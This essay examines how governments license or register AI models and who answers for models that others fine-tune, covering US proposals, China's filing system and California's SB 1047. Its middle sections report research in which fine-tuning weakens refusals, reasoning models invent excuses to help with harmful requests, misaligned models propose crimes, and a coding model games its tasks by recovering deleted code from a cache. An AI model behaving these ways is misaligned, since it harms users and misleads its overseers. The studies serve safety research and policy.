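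Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that industry can more easily capture an agency that lacks expertise. They suggested subsidizing smaller applicants, requiring former officials to wait before working for companies they had regulated, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. A high threshold probably protects smaller companies better than these measures, since a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay for an application. This reasoning fails for fine-tuners under the 2024 bill. A fine-tuner might spend a thousandth of what the original developer spent on training, but nearly as much on testing and reporting.

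Altman's later testimony complicates the suspicion that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025, two years after he asked for licensing, he asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down". If he had seen licences mainly as a barrier to rivals, he gave up that barrier while rivals were multiplying. But OpenAI's interests may have changed in those two years, and an agency that seemed useful in 2023 may have come to look like a source of delay.

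The power to take away a licence, which Graham and Altman agreed would give companies a strong reason to behave, does almost nothing once a model's weights are published, since the copies stay in circulation. A regulator can therefore act effectively only before release, and supporters of licensing can reasonably say that a review is worth most at that point. Under the 2024 bill, the office would have judged whether a model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs, but anyone who downloads the weights can train those safeguards away. The bill gave no guidance on whether the office should take this into account. If the office ignored it, its approval would mean little, and if it took it fully into account, it might have to refuse every open-weight model with dangerous knowledge in it. A refusal would deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of the benefits of open models,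 while a developer outside American jurisdiction could publish something similar anyway.

It is also unclear whether anyone can judge a model's safety well enough to license it. Marcus's comparison with medicines shows how much an approval system needs. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and researchers can give it to one group of patients and compare them with another. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its abilities can change after approval, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that no robust and comprehensive set of tests existed, and warned that rules made too early could lock in poor methods. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written just after the hearing, also objected to the timing and said Altman's proposal was not "ready for prime time".

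The 2024 bill dealt with this by limiting evaluations to how much a model helped a person create one of five kinds of threat, compared with what that person could do without it. Examiners are more likely to judge this correctly than to judge whether a model is safe in general. The bill also required staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, and authorised $50 million for its work. However, the bill did not cover other harms, so the office could not have required a test of whether B's software recognises sepsis.

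On balance, the case for requiring advance permission is strongest for the few companies that train the largest models, because the cost is small relative to their budgets and some mistakes, such as publishing dangerous weights, can't be undone. The case for requiring it of every fine-tuner is much weaker, unless fine-tuning often makes a model dangerous in ways the original developer's tests would miss. None of the four American proposals became law, so there are no American results to test these arguments against, although Congress has returned to the idea in several bills in 2026.

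### China's Interim Measures, 2023

China already had filing rules for other software. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the country's AI regulations, begins with a March 2022 rule for the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. Companies had to file an algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A January 2023 rule on synthetic voices, images and video extended filing to the companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to users.

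The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The filing procedures are compulsory for services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", in the English wording of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A chatbot that answers anyone's questions about politics or the news is a clear example.

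Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, divides the decision into four steps. The company first asks whether its product generates content. A model that only sorts or ranks things in the background may fall outside the rules, while adding a chat or summary function to old software can bring that software under them. The company then asks whether it offers the service to the public. If only its own staff use the tool, the Measures don't apply, but the laws on personal data and trade secrets still do.

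The third question is who provides the service. There can be more than one provider, because the term covers both a company that supplies a model through an interface for other software and a company that builds the model into its own app. Providers are legally responsible for the content as its producers. The last question is which procedure applies.

### Filing a model, registering a product

A company that offers its own model to the public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, through the regulator's local office. This filing is called *bei'an* in Chinese. According to Mondaq's guide to the procedure, *企业AI备案了吗？*, the company normally has to describe the model's origin, training data and capabilities, and how it manages content and risks. The same requirements apply if a company downloads an open-weight model that nobody has filed and runs it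 on its own servers under its own name, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

A product that directly calls a model already on file needs only a registration, called *dengji*, with the local office. The registration mainly covers who runs the product, which model it uses, what it offers and how the operator keeps it safe. Registration is normally still enough if the company writes special instructions for the model or lets it search the company's documents.

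A company that substantially retrains a filed model through fine-tuning, so that it controls what has become a separate model, may have to complete its own filing. No rule sets a numerical threshold for how much retraining is enough. Mondaq advises companies to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities are materially different, who controls it and who answers for its outputs. The 2024 American bill was clearer because it counted any fine-tuning of a covered model. The Chinese approach can spare a company that has made only a slight adjustment, but it leaves a fine-tuner unsure of its duties until an official gives an opinion.

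Car makers and industrial companies have used both routes. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company built an in-car assistant on a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, while Siemens completed a filing for its own model in December 2025. Foreign companies need a Chinese legal entity to apply, and the regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches the Chinese public without meeting the rules.

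*Bei'an* means putting something on record, but in practice it works like a licence, because a company can't launch without it. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that Apple's AI service for phones, Apple Intelligence, completed its filing on 8 July 2026, together with services from Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. Apple needed a further registration for tablets and laptops, reported in November in *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials in Beijing said in February that a filing there took two months on average.

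China's filing system has grown quickly. Figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for April from Mondaq, those for August from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the latest from the regulator's notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

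| Total up to | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that one company can file several services, so these are not counts of models or companies. Registrations rose by about 24 a month in the first four months of 2026 and by about 71 a month in the next six. Some of that increase probably reflects enforcement. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象* reports that the regulator began a four-month campaign against AI abuses at the end of April and put missing filings and registrations first on its list. Mondaq reports that the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, though that total covers every kind of violation.

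### What the filing checks, and what it leaves out

Much of the filing concerns a model's output. The Interim Measures require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content. ABC Color describes this as part of the state's control of information on the internet. The filing also covers training data and general safety measures. Mondaq's list of its contents has no separate item for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, though "risk control" is broad enough to include it. Testing under the American bill of 2024 would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

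Inspections in 2026 suggested that a completed filing is limited evidence of compliance. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports findings that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published on 6 December, after police inspected models and services already filed or registered. More than 60 percent of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, even though the filing covers training data. One leading developer had left the training and qualifications of its data labellers entirely to a supplier. More than 200 services had not met the general cybersecurity rules, and some models leaked personal data or passwords when attackers got around their safeguards. The bureau concluded that most operators concentrated on reducing wrong statements by their models and had little verifiable control over outputs and the movement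 of data.

These figures need some caution because the bureau didn't say how many companies it had inspected or how it chose them, and police who check paperwork for faults will usually find some. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a filed model is safe, and the bureau told companies that filing is a condition of entry and doesn't prove that a model is safe.

The police also found that many companies still believed the underlying model's filing covered their own products. In fact, anyone who calls a filed model and offers the result to the public must register and assess the product independently. China therefore leaves less of a gap than a law that applies only to the original developer, since a small company with a booking bot has its own duty and must display the name and filing number of the model behind it.

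The larger gaps are in services that the public never sees. If companies B and C were Chinese, C would probably need neither a filing nor a registration, because its triage software ranks patients for the nurses and generates nothing for the public. B's position would be less certain, because the Measures don't define "the public" and lawyers disagree about whether selling a standard product to many business customers counts as serving it. The assistant that books appointments on the hospital's website would need at least a registration. The EU, by contrast, imposes its longest list of duties on triage software and requires little more than a notice for the booking assistant.

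The Interim Measures also don't cover a company that trains a very capable model and keeps it for internal use. Anderljung and colleagues cited models that are never widely released as one reason to consider a development licence. Publishing weights for use abroad has its own procedure, which DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

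## Tests of how modification changes a model's risk, 2023 to 2026

Whether a fine-tuner such as company B should need its own licence, filing or safety assessment depends partly on how much a modification can change a model. The American bill of 2024 treated any fine-tuning of a covered model as significant, while Chinese officials decide case by case. Since 2023, researchers have been testing models before and after modifying them, which gives lawmakers firmer evidence.

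A modification can add risk by weakening a model's safeguards, so that it helps with requests it used to refuse, or by making the model more capable, so that its help is more useful. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards on purpose, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. But B is an honest company that wants a good medical model, so the experiments most relevant to B are those that used harmless training data.

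### Ordinary data and weaker safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

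| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers trained each model with one pass through its data, using Meta's recommended settings for Llama. Faster, rougher training generally weakened the safeguards more. Additional passes, each taking about as much computing as the first, did not necessarily weaken them further. Some kinds of request, including malware and fraud, were consistently more affected than others. B could therefore lose protection against malware by training on data unrelated to computers.

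Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Later researchers looked inside the models for the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so fine-tuning can make refusals fail by disturbing very little. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. This would also explain why the safeguards are often easy to restore.

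It is less certain how easily the harm from fine-tuning can be offset. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 of them cut the share of harmful responses from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1 percent, about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Reasoning models

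Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers add this skill in a later stage of training, often using maths or programming problems. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open-weight models that had this training with the chat models they started from. The models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. Some came from large companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and DeepSeek had distilled others from its R1 model.

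The researchers put 313 harmful requests to each model. The chat models gave unsafe answers less than 5 percent of the time, and their reasoning versions 60 to 95 percent of the time. In a substantial part of these cases, the written reasoning contained an excuse for complying. For example, a model asked for help with theft assumed the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested it. The models could still recognise harm when asked directly whether the same requests were safe, and correctly classified 95 to 99 percent of them as unsafe.

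One of the affected models, s1.1, was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched these examples for the phrases the model commonly used to excuse itself and found none, so a fine-tuner who read all the examples would have seen nothing wrong.

The jump looks much larger than the one Qi and colleagues found, but the two studies counted unsafe answers differently. Yong and Bach set their threshold at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers that scored 5. Yong and Bach also found a way to repair the damage. When they trained a 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 with 50 added examples of careful reasoning about safety, it refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests without losing its reasoning skill. This repair is very cheap, but a company will make it only if it knows that its model needs it.

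### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could also make a model malicious towards users who had not asked for anything harmful. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow training task emergent misalignment.

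Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They created 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. One copy, trained on bad advice about cars, proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

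Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a score for each, produced the same effect. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model never saw a bad answer written by someone else, only scores for its own, so a faulty grading program might be enough to cause the problem.

Because companies do not usually train models only on deliberately bad advice, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share was three quarters. They warned against treating these as safe limits, because earlier research had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data. When they trained on ordinary text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started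 out slightly misaligned. Broad misalignment would probably become B's main worry only if its medical data were very bad.

Repair was quick here too. After 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code was almost back to normal on the 44 questions. Training the same model on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level by the end of the repair. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of incomplete repair in a model that also handles images. Later training on harmless data lowered the misalignment score of its answer to one prompt from 95 to 55, but the new answer was still judgmental and stereotyped.

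Results also depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 open-weight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. The paper also points out that the usual rates depend on the small set of questions, the grader and the cut-off, and can make a model that has become less competent look malicious. A law that set a maximum "misalignment rate" for modified models would have all these problems.

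### Traces in the original model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in a public collection of web text. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this feature more active. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and turning it down in the fine-tuned copies removed most of the misbehaviour.

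The 2026 studies support the idea that fine-tuning activates something already present in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62 percent in models that had behaved well. When the researchers searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test that extracted the persona structure before anyone had fine-tuned the model to misbehave, which makes it less likely that the structure is just a by-product of that training.

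Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured the internal activity of the original models as they read the test questions, and could predict from it how aligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. If this holds for other models, an original developer could estimate in advance where its model is likely to go wrong when someone else modifies it. No developer could yet use this research result to certify a model.

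### How much ability a cheap addition gives

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, for comparing additions to a model as different as a calculator, a better prompt and a round of fine-tuning. The gain is the ratio C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same test score without the addition. A gain of 5 means that the addition helped as much on that test as training with five times the compute.

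They calculated the gains from other researchers' published results. Most additions had a gain above 5 and some above 20, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. The best example for B is Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the training compute, the same share as B's. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates.

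If B achieved a gain of 20 in medicine, its version would perform as well in that field as a model trained with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, although B itself had used only 3 × 10^23. Other additions require no training. One agent that could plan and learn from its mistakes had a gain above 10 on a programming test, but it used about 80 times as much computing to answer. Distillation had a gain of about 10 for roughly 2.5 percent of the training compute.

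Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Several are lower bounds, and nearly all apply to one kind of task, whereas more training improves a model in general. The estimates are also dated, because they mostly describe older models that had never learned to use tools or reason step by step. Original developers now teach both before release, so a modifier in 2026 probably has less to gain from the same techniques. The recommendation that followed from the estimates has lasted better. Because nobody knows what people will add to a model after release, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that developers should start protective measures at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous.

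### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find the upper limit of the model's risk by acting as a skilled attacker with a computing budget on the order of a million dollars or more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how capable the model became in biology and cybersecurity. It compares the model with o3, a stronger OpenAI model with closed weights, and with three open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

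In biology the modified model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. It was generally the strongest open-weight model compared, but it scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

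The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity ability. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. The model failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. It had already had long general training in cybersecurity work.

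OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the weights. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though the SecureBio results are consistent with it.

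Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They gave gpt-oss the extra training but tested the rival open models as released, so those models' worst cases may be more dangerous than the tests showed. The comparison may therefore overstate how much danger gpt-oss added, and nobody had measured how dangerous the existing open models already were. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could carry open models past the threshold without any single release looking like a large step.

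### A modifier with a large budget

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, did far more to its base model than B would. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued the training on a large body of code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor tested the original and modified models with its own software around them:

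| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The gain is largest on Cursor's own test, whose tasks resemble those Cursor trained the model on. Moonshot itself reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which nearly removes the difference on that test. Still, Cursor's modifications brought an open model close to the best closed ones in one commercially important field.

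The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base, and Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute went into its own additional training. If the other 15 percent was used by Moonshot, the original developer, then Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. "Fine-tuning" would be an odd word for that much training, and a law that treats modifiers as minor contributors would misdescribe Cursor's role.

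Heavy training also created a problem that Moonshot could not have tested for. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 became good enough to find unintended ways of passing its tasks. In one case it reconstructed deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of writing it again. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it found and diagnosed such tricks with automated monitoring tools. Wang and colleagues had seen a related risk at OpenAI, where models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in other situations, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test.

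### Taking dangerous knowledge out beforehand

If safeguards are easy to lose, an original developer can try to keep its model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in one version a small model then checked some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

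The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted relearning the hazardous material even when the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

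The 300 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion in the original training. Filtering therefore held up against a modification in the same range as B's 0.1 percent, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a budget like Cursor's. The models were also small, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a person would need to do harm. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. It also calls filtering a blunt instrument, because filtering removes knowledge with good uses too.

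Removing only part of the biology text from a model's training data may not reduce its biology ability. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without that reduction.

A model trained on filtered data still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. A modifier who connects such a model to a search tool can therefore supply what the original developer left out, without changing the weights. None of the safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers add that a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the model, which limits how much this weakness matters.

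### Fine-tuning compute as a measure of added risk

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards have survived. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples can undo much of a model's safety training, and fine-tuning on 50 or 120 well-chosen examples can restore most of it. The content of the data matters far more than the amount. B's run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be more than enough for either result.

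The compute used to modify a model tracks changes in ability somewhat better, because Cursor's large gains came from a very large amount of training. But Wallace and colleagues used a lot of compute on cybersecurity for almost no gain, and tools can add ability with no training compute at all. Heavy use of compute is therefore a good reason to examine a modified model, but light use is weak evidence that the model is safe. California's SB 1047 of 2024 and the EU's guidelines of 2025 both used the compute of a modification to decide when a modifier takes on its own duties.

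Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out an alternative in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, an outside study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. A regulator could directly measure how far a modified model's abilities or individual answers differ from the original's, or it could use stand-ins such as the compute and data used for the change. The European Commission (2025) says its guidelines drew on the series that includes this study. Direct measurement is closer to what lawmakers care about, and a few hundred test questions would have caught the failures that Qi and colleagues and Yong and Bach describe. But a modifier gets test results only after training, and they vary with the questions and the grader.

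### Base model or modifier

One way to assign responsibility is to hold one company's contribution fixed and vary the other's. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on either good or bad advice, and only the bad advice made it malicious, so the difference came from the modifier's choice of data. O'Brien and colleagues gave the same further training to models originally trained on filtered or unfiltered data. Only the models trained on unfiltered data had the hazardous knowledge, so the difference came from the original developer.

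For severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, most of the evidence points to the base model as the source of the risk. A modifier on a small budget can expose knowledge the model already has much more easily than it can add new knowledge. The original developer and the modifier share responsibility for lost refusals, because the developer built safeguards that break easily and the modifier broke them. The modifier is responsible for errors in its own field, such as those of a model that learned from mislabelled patient records. A modifier that trains on Cursor's scale is also responsible for much of the model's ability, so there is a strong case for treating it like an original developer.

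### What each company could have detected

Company A can't see the data of people who download its weights, and as Williams and colleagues point out, it can't foresee every modification. It can still test a worst case before release, as OpenAI did. It can also fine-tune its model on a few ordinary datasets to see whether it still refuses harmful requests, which would cost far less. If A instead sells fine-tuning on its own servers, it can test every customer's model afterwards and, as Qi and colleagues suggest, add safety examples to every customer's data. Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't have helped in the cases of accidental damage, because the data contained none.

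B can use a public set of test questions to compare the model's refusals before and after its own training. A small company can do this, and B is the only one in the chain sure to have both versions of the model. Subtler problems are harder for B to detect. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 percent bad data, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. But they had built their detection tool from GPT-4o's own training text, which outsiders don't have. A could build such a tool for its open model and publish it with the weights, and B could then run the check itself.

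Hospital C sees only how the finished system behaves in the emergency department. Its nurses may notice a strange ranking, but they have no reason to ask triage software for malware, so they would never learn that it had stopped refusing such requests.

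## California's SB 1047 and its rule for modified models, 2024

Researchers had not yet run most of these experiments when California's legislators had to decide who should answer for a modified model. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to require developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters. Legislators changed its rule for modified models three times before passing the bill in August, and each version divided responsibility between companies A and B differently.

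The final text targeted "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. Harm to a patient whom hospital C's software ranks too low would not qualify. The bill would have mattered if someone had used B's version, with its weakened safeguards, for an attack.

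### The limited duty exemption

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, the ability to enable a critical harm, even after other people modified it. A developer that made this determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

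The California Legislature's amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made this step optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it if the planned model would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked dangerous abilities or one that already had the exemption. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. An honest mistake was not a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

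A developer that didn't claim the exemption could train its model under the bill's precautions, test it and then claim the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce therefore overstated the problem when it called this a catch-22, in which a developer had to test a model to claim the exemption but couldn't train the model until it had claimed the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a better objection in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which was that developers would be certifying their own models before the models existed. The committee also thought it made little sense for a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky to excuse some of them entirely, and it removed the exemption.

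The limited duty exemption was risk-based, but after June whether a developer had duties depended on compute and money.

### The rules for modified models

The April text called any copy of a model a "derivative model", whether or not anyone had changed it, and most of the duties applied only to models that were not derivatives. The text set no limit on how much a modifier could change, so B would have had none of those duties even if it had trained the model for longer than A had. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against several criticisms, accepts that this was a real problem. The Assembly committee also found that the definition didn't require a derivative to belong to someone else, so A could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

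Wiener promised changes to the bill, saying that a developer would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned its model and that he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The California Legislature's text of 5 June accordingly stopped treating a model as a derivative once a modifier had used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. It also dropped the test of similar performance and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million.

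The 25 percent threshold was far above the amount of fine-tuning that can change a model's behaviour. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model that called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Another group fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state. Under the June rule, the original developer would still have been responsible for the new version's answers.

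The committee made a similar comparison using token counts. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which was even further from the compute needed to fine-tune on 200,000 tokens than from the compute used in a full training run. It admitted that an original developer might be unable to guarantee safety after modifications below the threshold, but let a state regulator change the figure from 2027.

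In August legislators added a cost condition. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could change this. The last column of the table shows how much compute a fine-tuner of A's model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, would have had to use to become responsible for the result.

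| Version | Models covered | Fine-tuning needed to take over from A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | No amount was enough |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Committee amendments, June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Final text, August | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |

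### A and B under the final text

The California Legislature's final text defined a "covered model derivative" as a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, lightly fine-tuned, changed in other ways or combined with other software. It gave the original developer duties concerning all of these copies.

Whether A's model was covered depended on the market price of cloud computing when A began training. In his blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, cites a rough 2024 estimate of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 FLOP. At those prices A's run cost between $210 million and $330 million, so the bill covered the model. B's run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP used a hundredth of the threshold compute. It cost between $210,000 and $330,000, at most about a thirtieth of the cost threshold, so B would have had no duties under the bill. Someone who spent $20 million on retraining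 A's model would have had none either, because $20 million bought less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Before training, A would have had to protect its model against theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include a testing procedure for both the model and its derivatives, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications. Before release, A would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. A could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked A's compliance every year.

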